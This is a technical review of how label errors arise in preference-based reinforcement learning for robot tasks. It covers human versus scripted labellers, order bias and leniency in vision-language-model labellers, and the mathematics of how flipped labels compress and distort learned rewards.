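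Conflicts between criteria can be common. *HandWorldBench* (2026) asked people to compare computer-generated videos of hands, once for visual quality and once for overall performance. Of the pairs with a clear winner on both, 38.7% had a different winner on each. Some researchers settle such conflicts before labelling begins. The instructions in *S-EPOA* (2024) tell labellers to prefer a walker that stands upright, and to consider speed only if both walkers are upright or neither is. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) instead asks about speed, stride and torso height separately, which leaves them to be weighed later.

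**Disagreement** persists even when everyone watches carefully. Navasardyan and colleagues found that some evaluators counted lifting an object as success even though the robot then dropped it, while the RoboGrade score required the object to be in place at the end. In labels from real people, nobody knows which disagreements reflect differences like this and which are mistakes. To study the two separately, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates users who weight the same aspects of movement differently, then adds mistakes that alter 16% or 28% of their labels.

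### How often people disagree

The two people in the RoboGrade comparison agreed on 88% of pairs, but this agreement rate alone is not enough to determine an error rate.

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, cite a disagreement rate of about 25% as evidence that realistic error rates lie between 5% and 38%, a range they take from a paper on language models. The step from disagreement to error needs an assumption. Suppose every pair has one right answer, and two labellers each miss it independently with probability e. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

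disagreement rate = 2e(1 − e)

If two labellers make mistakes independently and at the same rate, a disagreement rate of 25% implies that each has an error rate of about 15%, and the 12% in RoboGrade implies about 6%. If they disagree because they want different things, there may be no mistakes at all. If both miss the same slipping gripper, they agree and are both wrong. Disagreement between people is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on their errors.

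### Human and scripted labels on the same clips

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared people's labels with a scripted teacher's on a simulated two-legged walker that had to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips. They could choose either clip, call the two equal, or say they couldn't tell, and the majority answer became the label. The first batch of clips was the same for all three tasks and both kinds of labeller, and came from a walker that had not yet trained on any task.

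The scores below compare each policy's return under the reference reward with the return of a policy trained directly on that reward. A score of 1 means the two policies did equally well.

| Task | Human and scripted labels that matched in the first round | Score after one round of labels (human / scripted) | Score after the last round (human / scripted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
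| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

By the usual definition, the crowd's error rate in the first round was between 25% and 42%. Yet its labels produced policies that scored higher on the reference reward than those produced by the "correct" labels. Metcalf and colleagues think that ties explain this. Early clips show mostly aimless movement, so the crowd called many pairs equal, and every tie counted as an error. The scripted teacher never declared a tie, so it taught the reward model a firm preference even when both clips showed aimless movement.

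The scripted labels did better than people's labels later on, most clearly for standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide the walker once it is close to the target behaviour. But agreement between people had also risen by then, with Fleiss' kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when everyone agrees) going from about 0.1 to 0.45. That pattern would also appear if people shared an idea of good standing that differed from the reference reward. Because the reference reward produced both the scripted labels and the final scores, the experiment cannot show whether the walker trained on people's labels stood worse or stood in a way that people liked and the reference reward penalised.

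Agreement did not identify the most useful labels either. After one round of training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the walking policy scored 0.56, against 0.87 with 100 random pairs. For standing, the scores were 0.55 and 0.66. For running, the high-agreement pairs scored slightly higher, but by less than the variation between runs. Training on the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement was worst on all three tasks, so people's agreement carries some information, but discarding disputed pairs is not a way to remove errors.

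### What people judge when they compare

Two labellers with the same goal can give opposite answers because they may compare different things. A scripted teacher adds up the reference reward over each segment. Suppose the reward at each step is how many centimetres the drawer is open. In segment A, the drawer starts 10 cm open and the arm does nothing for ten steps, for a total of 100. In segment B, the arm steadily pulls a shut drawer open to 5 cm over ten steps, for a total of 27.5. The scripted teacher picks A, but many people would pick B because the arm is opening the drawer.

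Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best available. Let V*(s) be the highest return that the robot could collect from state s onwards, and let R(A) again be the sum of rewards in segment A. If actions have predictable results,

regret(A) = V*(start of A) − (R(A) + V*(end of A))

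The regret is zero when every action was optimal. Knox and colleagues predicted labels with the logistic formula of the Bradley-Terry model, but replaced the difference in summed reward with the difference in regret, so that the segment with less regret is more likely to be preferred. In one of their examples, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second car's reward, so the first has the higher sum. But the second has less regret, because its driver did as well as possible from a terrible position.

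They tested this on 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned the exact rewards of a delivery game on a grid. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Regret described people's answers better than summed reward, but neither model described them well, since a loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the person's actual answer a probability of about 57%. Policies learned with the regret model reached near-optimal play more often when there were few labels, but both models led to near-optimal play when there were many.

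Whether people label by regret or by summed reward depends partly on how someone asks them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the same rewards and then varied the labelling screen. People who saw each segment's summed reward chose more in line with summed reward, and people who saw its regret chose more in line with regret, although nobody told them to use the numbers. Training people to use one measure had a similar effect within the same game. Rewording the question also shifted the answers, but less consistently. These effects are systematic, and Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulations that treating a person's systematic biases as random noise can be worse than learning nothing from the person.

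### The lost handle

Müller and Kudenko describe a pair of states that is hard to label even when the labeler can see both perfectly. In one, the gripper has lost the handle but the drawer is further open. In the other, the gripper holds the handle firmly but the drawer is less open. Under their rule, the first state is better because the drawer's position takes priority over the gripper's. If the reward instead adds a term for each, which state is better depends on the weights.

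A person might ask instead which arm will finish sooner. If the first arm needs 20 steps to regain its grip and five more to pull, while the second needs ten steps of pulling, the second is ahead. Part of the conflict then becomes a prediction, which depends on how skilful the labeller thinks the robot is. Someone who expects the first arm to recover the handle at once will prefer the drawer that is further open. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) confirmed in a human study that beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affect preferences.

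None of these answers is a mistake. A labeller would be mistaken if it thought the first gripper still held the handle, or misjudged which drawer was further open. A single image from a fixed camera may not show whether the fingers touch the handle, in which case the labeller lacks information that the reference reward uses. In RL-VLM-F the labeller could not see the arm, so it could only have judged by the drawer. If the reference reward favoured a firm grip, that would have counted against the labeller.

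### Which labels were wrong on Sweep Into

The Sweep Into task raises the opposite problem, because the reference itself may be wrong. The AI labels led to a better policy than the scripted ones, and they were based on a narrower criterion than the reference reward. The prompt described the goal as minimising the distance between the cube and the hole, whereas the environment's reward also includes a term for grasping the cube.

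Suppose one image shows the cube in the gripper 20 cm from the hole, and another shows it loose on the table 15 cm away. If the reward's grasping term is large enough, the scripted teacher picks the first. An AI labeller that picks the second is marked wrong, but it has answered its prompt correctly, and a user who wants the cube in the hole, however it gets there, would probably agree with it. A labeller that picks a loose cube at 20 cm over a loose cube at 15 cm is wrong by its own prompt. Wang and colleagues scored every label against the environment's reward, so their accuracy figures count both cases as errors.

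Wang and colleagues did not retrain the scripted version without the grasping term, so it is uncertain whether that term explains the better policy. Two other results are reasons not to treat the better policy as proof of better labels. The reward learned from the AI labels did not reach its highest value at the end of an expert's run on this task, so it was also flawed. And in the PLARE experiments, labels from the reference reward led to a much higher success rate on Sweep Into than AI labels did. A reference reward can include a term that the user does not care about and still lead to a better policy, for instance because a robot that grasps the cube controls it more reliably.

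### Reading an accuracy figure

An accuracy of 70% for an AI labeller means that it agreed with a particular reference on 70% of a particular set of pairs. Changing only the pairs can change the accuracy considerably. In *HandWorldBench*, the automatic scores matched people's choices on 73.7% of pairs when the gap between the two scores was small, and on 88.9% when it was large. Accuracy also depends on how ties are treated. For smoothness over time, one of the criteria in *HandWorldBench*, people answered "tie" in 1,259 of 2,792 responses, and the agreement rate excludes all of these. Müller and Kudenko also leave out pairs on which the AI labeller expressed no preference.

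High accuracy is good evidence that the labeller can identify what is happening in the images, if the reference depends on things visible in them. It is weaker evidence that the labels reflect what the user wants, since the user didn't help write the reference. Low accuracy is even harder to interpret. If 30 of 100 labels are wrong, the errors could all be on near-ties that no user would care about, or they could all favour a gripper hovering near the handle. The crowd in the walker experiment would have scored between 58% and 75% in its first round, so an AI labeller at 70% may match the reference as well as people do.

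Checking whether an AI labeller agrees with a user requires labels from that user. The user could label a sample of the pairs the AI labelled, twice, some days apart, with buttons for "equal" and "can't tell". The user's agreement with their own earlier answers gives a realistic target for the AI labeller. The pairs on which the user is consistent but the AI labeller differs are worth examining.

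## Where the errors in AI labels come from

Two labellers can each get 30% of pairs wrong and still make quite different mistakes. One may slip at random, while the other fails whenever the gripper covers the handle. The *noise function* describes this difference. For each pair of segments, it gives the probability that the label contradicts the reference reward:

ε(A, B) = P(label contradicts the reference | A comes first, B comes second)

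The label error rate is the average of ε over the pairs that the program happens to draw.

With *uniform noise*, ε is the same for every pair. The "mistaken" teacher in B-Pref, which flips 10% of its answers, works this way. The "noisy" teacher in B-Pref does not, because its errors depend on how far apart the segments are. If R* is the return under the reference reward, its noise function is

ε(A, B) = 1 / (1 + exp(|R*(A) − R*(B)|))

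When ε varies, the error rate depends on the pairs as well as on the labeller. Suppose a labeller gets 45% of pairs wrong when two drawers are open by almost the same amount, and 5% wrong when the difference is obvious. If nine out of ten pairs are close, as they might be early in training, its error rate is 41%. If three out of ten are close, the same labeller's error rate is 17%.

The word "noise" may also be misleading because it implies that repeating a query would often change the answer, and in one test it rarely did. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, showed three vision-language models clips of robots losing progress. On clips that a model had judged correctly both forwards and backwards, repeating the question with the same images changed only 5% to 7% of the answers. If wrong answers are as stable as right ones, taking the majority of several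 answers from the same model would remove few errors.

### Segments that look alike

Wang and colleagues measured how the accuracy of their labels varied with the difficulty of the image pair. They sorted the pairs into ten groups by the difference in task progress between the two images. In Open Drawer, for example, progress is how far the arm has pulled the drawer out. As the difference grew, the share of correct labels generally rose, and the shares of wrong labels and "no preference" answers fell. The pattern was clearest for CartPole, Open Drawer and Soccer. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task.

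Some of the errors on close pairs may occur because the labeller lacked relevant information. When two drawers are equally far open, the "correct" label can depend on the position of the gripper, which the labeller could not see.

Close pairs are most common at the start of training, when every attempt fails. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes two attempts at a button-pressing task. In one, the arm veers upwards, and in the other it drifts left and backwards, but not as far. Neither reaches the button, and it is hard to say which is better. The labeller was GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, which read the coordinates of the arm and the button as text. When it replaced the scripted teacher in the PEBBLE loop, it agreed with that teacher on only 58.2% of pairs, and the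 policy stayed poor throughout.

Tu and colleagues then queried each pair in both orders and kept it only if the two answers agreed, which raised accuracy to 64.8%. When they also had the language model write an imagined, better attempt for the reward model to learn from, accuracy on the robot's real attempts rose to 72.3%, even though this second change did not alter the labeller or its prompt. They attribute the gain to the improved policy, which produced more varied attempts that were easier to tell apart. Bad labels can have the opposite effect, keeping the policy poor so that it continues to produce pairs that are hard to label.

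### Order bias

A labeller with order bias tends to choose the item in one position, first or second, regardless of what the items contain. Researchers can measure this bias without knowing the correct labels by showing the labeller each pair in both orders and counting how often it chooses each position.

Müller and Kudenko had AI models label pairs of images from seven simulated tasks. For each task, they took 100 images from an expert policy's runs, covering the whole range of progress, and paired every image with every image in both orders, which gave 10,000 queries. Ovis2, an open model with 16 billion parameters, labelled the four Meta-World tasks. Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters, labelled the three tasks in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with many other objects in view.

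| Task | Labeller | Chose first image | Chose second image | No preference | Accuracy when it chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | Ovis2 | 1,906 | 8,094 | 0 | 59.4% |
| Open window | Ovis2 | 639 | 9,361 | 0 | 54.7% |
| Open drawer | Ovis2 | 567 | 9,335 | 98 | 47.7% |
| Open door | Ovis2 | 1,117 | 8,857 | 26 | 48.5% |
| Open microwave | Qwen3-VL | 5,436 | 3,951 | 613 | 75.3% |
| Turn on top burner | Qwen3-VL | 5,356 | 4,081 | 563 | 70.2% |
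| Turn on light | Qwen3-VL | 3,703 | 5,590 | 707 | 60.4% |

Ovis2 chose the second image at least 80% of the time on all four of its tasks, whereas an unbiased labeller would choose each position equally often. On the drawer and door tasks, it was slightly less accurate than a labeller that always chose the second image, which would be right 49.5% of the time. That figure is just under half because 100 of the queries pair an image with itself, so neither choice is correct.

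The counts also show how accurate the labeller was when it preferred the same image in both orders. There were 4,950 pairs of different images. If the labeller picks the same position in both orders, it contradicts itself, and exactly one of its two answers is right. To prefer the same image both times, it has to choose the first position once and the second position once. On the window task, Ovis2 chose the first image 639 times, so it was consistent on at most 639 pairs. If it had contradicted itself on every pair, it would have given 4,950 correct labels. It gave about 5,470, so it was consistently right on about 520 more pairs than it was consistently wrong. With at most 639 consistent pairs, at least nine in ten of them must have been right.

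By the same calculation, at least six in ten of the consistent answers on the drawer task were wrong. Order bias was therefore hiding fairly good judgement on the window task and bad judgement on the drawer task. Discarding contradictory answers would leave mostly correct labels for the window and mostly wrong ones for the drawer.

Qwen3-VL was less biased, and the direction of its bias varied by task. It favoured the first image for the microwave and the burner, and the second for the light. A correction measured on one task may therefore increase the bias on another.

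Larger models also show order bias in at least one other setting. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested models on HPDv3, a collection of human preferences between pictures. Swapping the two pictures changed accuracy by 30.2 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 32.6 for GPT-5 and 34.6 for Qwen3-VL-8B. These were not robot images, and Qwen3-VL's milder imbalance in the kitchen suggests that the size of the bias depends heavily on the material. Still, the three models differed so little that a better model may not have much less order bias.

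Position bias is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of work on language models. In such pairs, the order of the candidates can decide which one the model picks.

The share of labels that change when the two options are swapped is a less specific measure of position bias, because it also includes random answers. A labeller that tossed a coin would contradict itself on half of all pairs without favouring either position. *AesRM* (2026), a paper on the visual quality of videos, reports that an existing judge, UniRM, reversed its preference on 29.9% of pairs in one collection and 10.4% in another. Tu and colleagues discarded 34% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task, because the answers in the two orders did not match.

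Some researchers randomise the order instead, so that the bias favours neither segment on average. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) does this when comparing videos to rank robot policies. Individual labels can still be wrong, but the errors do not consistently help one policy.

### Differences that do not exist

A labeller may also mark one segment as better when neither is. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common when both segments are good or both are bad. In these cases the model generates a spurious reason for preferring one.

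In Müller and Kudenko's counts, Ovis2 never answered "no preference" on the button and window tasks, although the prompt allowed it. It must therefore have picked a winner in all 100 queries where the two images were identical.

Larger models may rate more pairs as equal. In Tu and colleagues' tests on the drawer task, GPT-4o was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini and also gave more ties. It cost about 20 times as much per word processed.

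Luu and colleagues avoid the problem by having the model rate each segment separately, so it can rate two poor attempts as bad. But ratings contain errors too. Two rating levels worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, where the puck is either in or not, and three worked best for opening a drawer. Four levels did worse on both tasks, probably because the model applied the finer grades inconsistently.

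In the same experiments, Luu and colleagues tried label smoothing, a standard correction that assumes a fixed share of labels is wrong at random, but it did not help. They suspect the share was hard to estimate, but errors that were not uniform could also explain the result.

### What the images leave out

Some labels are wrong because the images do not contain the answer, for example when a single fixed camera does not show whether the fingers touch the handle. A better model would not help in these cases, but a second camera might.

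*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well vision-language models judge whether a robot has succeeded. Their accuracy depended more on the kind of visual evidence needed than on the type of robot or task. Models were nearly always right when success depended on an object moving visibly, but close to guessing when it depended on parts making contact. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures) above 0.60, and guessing scores 0.50.

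A still image also does not show motion. In an example from Tu and colleagues, an arm next to an object could be approaching it or moving away. RL-VLM-F cannot distinguish the two because it compares single images. *Robometer* (2026) compares whole videos, and its preference accuracy was 27.0% higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which compared only the last frames of two attempts of different quality. Robometer had also been trained on robot videos beforehand, so the missing frames do not explain the whole gap.

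Some robot mistakes can be detected only with information about what happened earlier. A robot may finish one part of a task and later undo it, and the two most recent frames may not show the loss. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared two specialised models on such cases. Robo-Dopamine, which processes two frames at a time, detected 41% of the setbacks, while Robometer, which processes the sequence, detected 90%. The models differ in other ways too, but Robo-Dopamine was more accurate on the full test set, so general ability does not explain its low score here.

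Information can also be lost between the image and the label. The second query in RL-VLM-F includes no images, so if the first answer says that a closed drawer is slightly open, the model can't correct the mistake in the second. R2S-Eval has the same weakness because its labeller compares written descriptions of two videos.

### Unfamiliar scenes

Vision-language models learn mostly from ordinary pictures, and simulated objects can look quite unlike real ones. Müller and Kudenko think this may explain why Ovis2 did badly on two Meta-World tasks. The drawer in one is bright green, and the door in the other is solid black with an oddly shaped handle. Müller and Kudenko had already removed the coloured balls that mark the goal and the gripper's fingertips, in case they distracted the model.

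Labels were more accurate in Franka Kitchen, which looks more realistic. This fits the explanation but does not confirm it, because the kitchen tasks also used a different model and a longer prompt. Fine-tuning PaliGemma on captioned images of the sweeping task led to a much better policy. This is better evidence, because it suggests that PaliGemma's original labels were less accurate because the model was unfamiliar with the scene.

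In *TREND*, Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) measured the error rate of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast commercial model from Google, on three Meta-World tasks. They write in the introduction that up to 40% of labels from vision-language models can be wrong. The measured rate was 36.4% for opening a drawer and up to 50% for using a hammer and pressing a button. At 50%, the labels are no more informative about the reference than coin tosses. They attribute the errors to the look of the simulation, the camera angle, and the model's difficulty in following events over time, but did not test these causes separately.

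Even on the drawer task, RL-VLM-F succeeded only about 20% of the time with these labels. Huang and colleagues note that every attempt in the original RL-VLM-F experiments started from the same position, whereas they varied the arm's starting position and the goal, so the lower success rate is not due to the labels alone.

A single error rate for opening a drawer can't be generalised far. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 36.4% of its labels wrong in one study and Ovis2 got 52.3% wrong in another, but the studies used different images and references. Müller and Kudenko took their images from successful runs, which include many clearly different stages of the task. Pairs from a half-trained policy would probably have been harder to label.

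### Vague instructions

The labeller also needs to know what the robot is supposed to do. In Franka Kitchen, the original instructions did not make clear which burner the robot should turn on, so Müller and Kudenko specified the top left one. They also told the model that the light switch was on a panel above the stove, where few people would expect it. They did this before measuring accuracy, so it is unclear how many errors the changes prevented.

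An instruction can state the goal clearly but give the model little basis for comparing unfinished attempts. In RL-VLM-F, the drawer prompt names only an end state and doesn't specify whether a hand on the handle counts as progress. The sweeping prompt mentions the distance between the cube and the hole, which gives the model a way to rank two failed attempts.

Zhao and Yang cite a 2026 benchmark, RoboRMBench, in which rephrasing an instruction while keeping its meaning changed a model's verdict on identical behaviour. They also found that adding a false line of text about the robot's progress could overturn correct verdicts.

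### Biases known from judges of text

Researchers have studied model judges for longer in text than in robotics, and they have documented several biases there. Only some of these carry over to robot videos:

| Bias in judging text | Counterpart in judging robots |
|---|---|
| Favouring an answer because of its position | The same bias, as Ovis2's labels show |
| Favouring longer answers | Possible when clips differ in length, but not within pairs of equal length |
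| Favouring the model's own answers | Usually none, because the labeller does not control the robot |

**Order bias** affects even reward models that score text but don't generate any. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found this bias in every language reward model tested, with differences of 2% to 28% between answer positions.

**Length** matters less in the PEBBLE loop because both segments have the same number of steps. It could matter when a labeller compares whole attempts, since a long video may show more activity without more progress. A model can also use clip length to guess the label. In the data used by Zhao and Yang, a clip's length and its place in the attempt were both related to whether the robot was making progress. Of the 120 clips showing progress, 97 came from the start of an attempt, compared with three of the 120 showing a setback. A model could therefore score well by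 recognising the robot's starting position.

**Preference for one's own output** has a counterpart in the method of Tu and colleagues. The language model writes an imagined attempt, and the program records it as better than the real one without comparing the two. This did little harm in their experiments, because the imagined attempts also scored higher on average under the reference reward. But if the language model misinterpreted the task, the reward model would learn the same error.

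Models that judge robots are also often too generous, a bias that is easy to miss in an accuracy figure. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models tend to assume success when the evidence is unclear. Some are too generous even when the evidence is clear. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), four models gave 4 or 5 points out of 5 to a robot that had moved an egg instead of an onion.

Some models also count attempts as successful more readily than others. *LIME* (2026) had four models judge the same navigation attempts. For one of the methods tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro counted 21.9% of attempts as successful and Qwen3-VL-8B counted 56.7%. All four models still ranked the same method first. When a model compares two segments, its leniency cancels out if it applies equally to both, but not if only one segment is unclear. The model might then prefer a segment where the gripper blocks the camera's view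 of the handle to one where the gripper is visibly short of it.

### Accuracy of models released in 2026

Nobody seems to have published how accurately 2026 models compare separate robot attempts in the way RL-VLM-F does. The closest measurements are of how accurately models judge whether a single clip shows the robot making or losing progress.

Liu and colleagues tested four models on 700 attempts that people had divided into stretches of progress and setback. When the models compared neighbouring frames, taken one second apart, accuracy was 33% for GPT-5.4, 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 59% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 recognised only 37% of the progress and 15% of the setbacks, but it was right 94% of the time when it reported progress. These figures could not all hold if it had labelled every pair as progress or setback, so many of its answers must have named neither,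 perhaps because little changes in one second. Scores below 50% therefore do not mean that the models usually mistook progress for setbacks.

Zhao and Yang used clips from the same collection but showed the model up to 12 frames at once and made it choose between progress and setback. They also played each clip backwards, which should reverse the model's answer if it is following the motion.

| Model | Progress recognised | Setbacks recognised | Setbacks recognised, with the opposite answer when reversed |
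|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 89% | 79% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 87% | 78% | 62% |

These models are newer than those Liu and colleagues tested, but the task was also easier, so the higher scores don't measure how much models have improved. All three ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning and at low image resolution, and might do better with more reasoning or higher resolution.

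Every model had more trouble recognising setbacks than progress. The reversal test lowered their scores further, by about 10 points for Gemini and GPT and 16 for Qwen. These drops came from clips that the models judged correctly but judged the same way when the motion was reversed, so the models may have relied on something other than the motion.

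## What label errors do to the learned reward

Two labellers with the same error rate can lead to very different learned rewards, depending on which pairs they get wrong. For some kinds of error, the Bradley-Terry model lets us calculate the effect exactly. The simplest is uniform noise, where every label has the same chance of being flipped.

### Uniform flips

Suppose an ideal labeller would prefer segment A with probability p, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and each label then flips with probability e, whatever the pair. The recorded label is A if the labeller chose A and the label did not flip, or if the labeller chose B and it did. The probability of a label for A is therefore

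p̃ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

*ROPO* (2024), a paper on training chatbots from comparisons, derives the same formula and shows that flipped labels shift the probability by 2e · |p − ½|. The shift is zero for a 50–50 pair and grows as the preference becomes clearer. With e at 0.2, a probability of 0.95 falls to 0.77.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). When e is below 0.5, a pair's labels favour the better segment on average. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the reward model learns the reverse of the true order.

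With enough labels, the cross-entropy loss pushes the predicted probability towards p̃. The reward model then learns a difference in returns, the *fitted gap*, of ln(p̃ / (1 − p̃)). Since p̃ is at most 1 − e however much better one segment is, the fitted gap is at most ln((1 − e)/e).

| Flip rate | A true gap of 1 becomes | A true gap of 3 becomes | Largest possible fitted gap | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
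|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 3.00 | no limit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.83 | 2.20 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.57 | 1.22 | 1.39 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 25 times |

The last column is 1/(1 − 2e)², roughly the factor by which flips increase the number of labels needed. Flips multiply the better segment's expected lead by 1 − 2e, while the random error in the vote share falls only with the square root of the number of votes. If the ideal labeller would pick the better segment of a pair 60% of the time, about 100 labels without flips put its lead two standard errors above zero. With 20% flips it takes about 270, and with 40% about 2,500. The actual increase is larger for clear pairs, because their labels hardly vary without flips.

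These labels can be spread across similar pairs, since the reward model can pool information from them, but their errors have to be independent. Asking the same vision-language model the same question again would add little, because its answers rarely change.

### Large gaps shrink the most

Flips also change the relative sizes of the gaps. Suppose a shut drawer has a true return of 0, a half-open one 1 and an open one 4, so the gaps between neighbouring states are 1 and 3 and add up to 4. With 20% flips, fitting each of the three pairs separately gives gaps of 0.57, 1.22 and 1.32. The first two add up to 1.79 rather than 1.32, so no single reward fits all three pairs. If the labeller compares the three pairs equally often, training produces gaps of roughly 0.45 and 1.06, or 1.5 in total. The second gap is now about 2.4 times the first, down from three times.

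The distortion is worse when the labeller is otherwise perfect, like the "mistaken" teacher in B-Pref. A perfect labeller always picks the better segment, however small the difference, so with 20% of labels flipped, every pair implies the same gap of 1.39. Because these labels contain only the order of the segments, the fit puts the half-open drawer exactly midway between shut and open, whatever its true return.

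Flips can even reverse the order of two segments that the labeller never compared directly. Suppose segment X is 3 better than a shut drawer, segment Y is 2.8 better, and a third segment is 1.4 better. The labeller compares X with the shut drawer, Y with the third segment, and the third segment with the shut drawer. If those are the only comparisons, 20% flips shrink the gap of 3 to 1.22 and each gap of 1.4 to 0.76, so Y ends up at 1.52 and X at 1.22. Comparing every segment equally often with every other one prevents this, because the fit then ranks segments by the share of comparisons they win, and uniform flips pull all the shares towards one half without reordering them.

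One remedy is to build the flip rate e into the model by predicting e + (1 − 2e)p instead of p. Christiano and colleagues did this when they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a flip rate of 5%. The right value of e removes the compression of the fitted gaps, but too high a value makes them too wide. For example, if e is set to 20% but only 10% of labels are flipped, 90% of the labels on an obvious pair agree, while the model can predict at most 80%, so training keeps widening the gap.

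### When the right order is not enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model for chatbots only has to rank answers correctly. Any reward that rises whenever the true reward rises will pick the same best answer from a list, even if it compresses the gaps between answers. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that if a reward ranks all possible actions correctly, a policy that maximises it while staying close to the starting policy earns more true reward than the starting policy.

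Both arguments concern a single choice with a known reward. But a robot's actions have uncertain outcomes, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter. Suppose a slow pull always earns a return of 1, while a jerk earns 2.2 half the time and 0 otherwise. The jerk is slightly better, averaging 1.1. Now suppose 20% of the labels are flipped and the labeller compares each outcome only with the return of 0. The fitted returns are 0.57 instead of 1, and 1.05 instead of 2.2. The jerk now averages 0.52, so the robot learns to pull slowly, although the reward model ranks all three outcomes correctly.

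The loss here is small, but it can be large in other cases. At the same flip rate, a sure return of 2 has a fitted return of 0.99. An even chance of 0 or 100 has an average fitted return of at most 0.69, because no fitted gap can exceed 1.39. The robot would therefore choose the sure return of 2 over a gamble with an average return of 50.

Even without uncertainty, the fitted reward can rank behaviors wrongly, because a robot's return is a sum over many steps. A method such as RL-VLM-F learns a reward for single images and then sums it over the steps. Two steps with a true reward of 1 each have a lower total reward than a step at 0 followed by a step at 2.2. The fitted rewards reverse this order, giving 1.14 for the first pair and 1.05 for the second.

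The choice of pairs can decide the outcome. If the labeller also compares the returns of 1 and 2.2, as often as it makes the other two comparisons, their fitted values become 0.51 and 1.12. The jerk then averages 0.56 and wins again.

### Errors on close pairs

Label errors can be much less harmful if they become rarer as the reward gap between two segments grows. Suppose the labeller picks the better segment with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the true gap and β measures the labeller's skill. The fitted gap is then βΔ. Since every gap scales by the same factor, the ranking of policies does not change, even when outcomes are uncertain.

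Sun and colleagues calculated how accurate such a labeller would be if the true rewards followed a normal distribution. About 67% of the labels are correct when β times the standard deviation of the rewards is 1, and about 78% when it is 2. Accuracy therefore rises in the same way whether the labeller is more skilful or the segments' rewards vary more.

With enough labels from the labeller at 67% accuracy, a reward model would learn the true reward up to its scale. If 33% of a perfect labeller's answers were flipped at random, its accuracy would also be 67%, but its labels would contain no information about the size of any gap in reward.

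Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested the milder kind of noise on chatbots. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 pairs of answers labelled by a large reference reward model. For each new request, the program picked the answer that the small model scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates. The best score from the reference model that this method could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labelled pairs.

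The researchers then drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. The score still grew along a curve of the same form, but the fit was a little looser, with R² (1 for a perfect fit) falling from 0.992 to 0.951 for the smallest model. Aouad and colleagues suggest that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. Since they fitted the height and steepness of each curve separately, a good fit does not mean that the noise did no harm.

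### Order bias averages out

A labeller that favours one position has two error rates, one for when the better image comes first and one for when it comes second. Müller and Kudenko's counts for the button-pressing task are enough to estimate both. Their labeller, Ovis2, labelled 5,940 of 10,000 queries correctly and chose the second image 8,094 times. The better image came first in 4,950 queries and second in another 4,950, and the remaining 100 queries showed the same image twice.

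Ovis2 was wrong on roughly 71% of pairs when the better image came first, and on 9% when it came second. These estimates assume that its bias toward the second image also applied to the 100 identical pairs, so that it chose the second image in most of them. Let x be the number of correct labels when the better image came first, and y the number when it came second. Then x + y = 5,940. In the non-identical pairs, Ovis2 chose the second image correctly y times and wrongly 4,950 − x times. This gives about 1,440 for x and 4,500 for y.

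If the program chooses the order at random, each pair is equally likely to have either error rate, and the overall error rate is 40%. The reward model cannot learn the bias because it scores each segment separately, without its position as an input. Swapping the two segments and the label leaves the loss unchanged.

Nishimori and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any score that changes sign when the two items swap places, unequal error rates affect the expected loss in the same way as a single rate. That rate is the average of the two, weighted by how often the better item is in each position.

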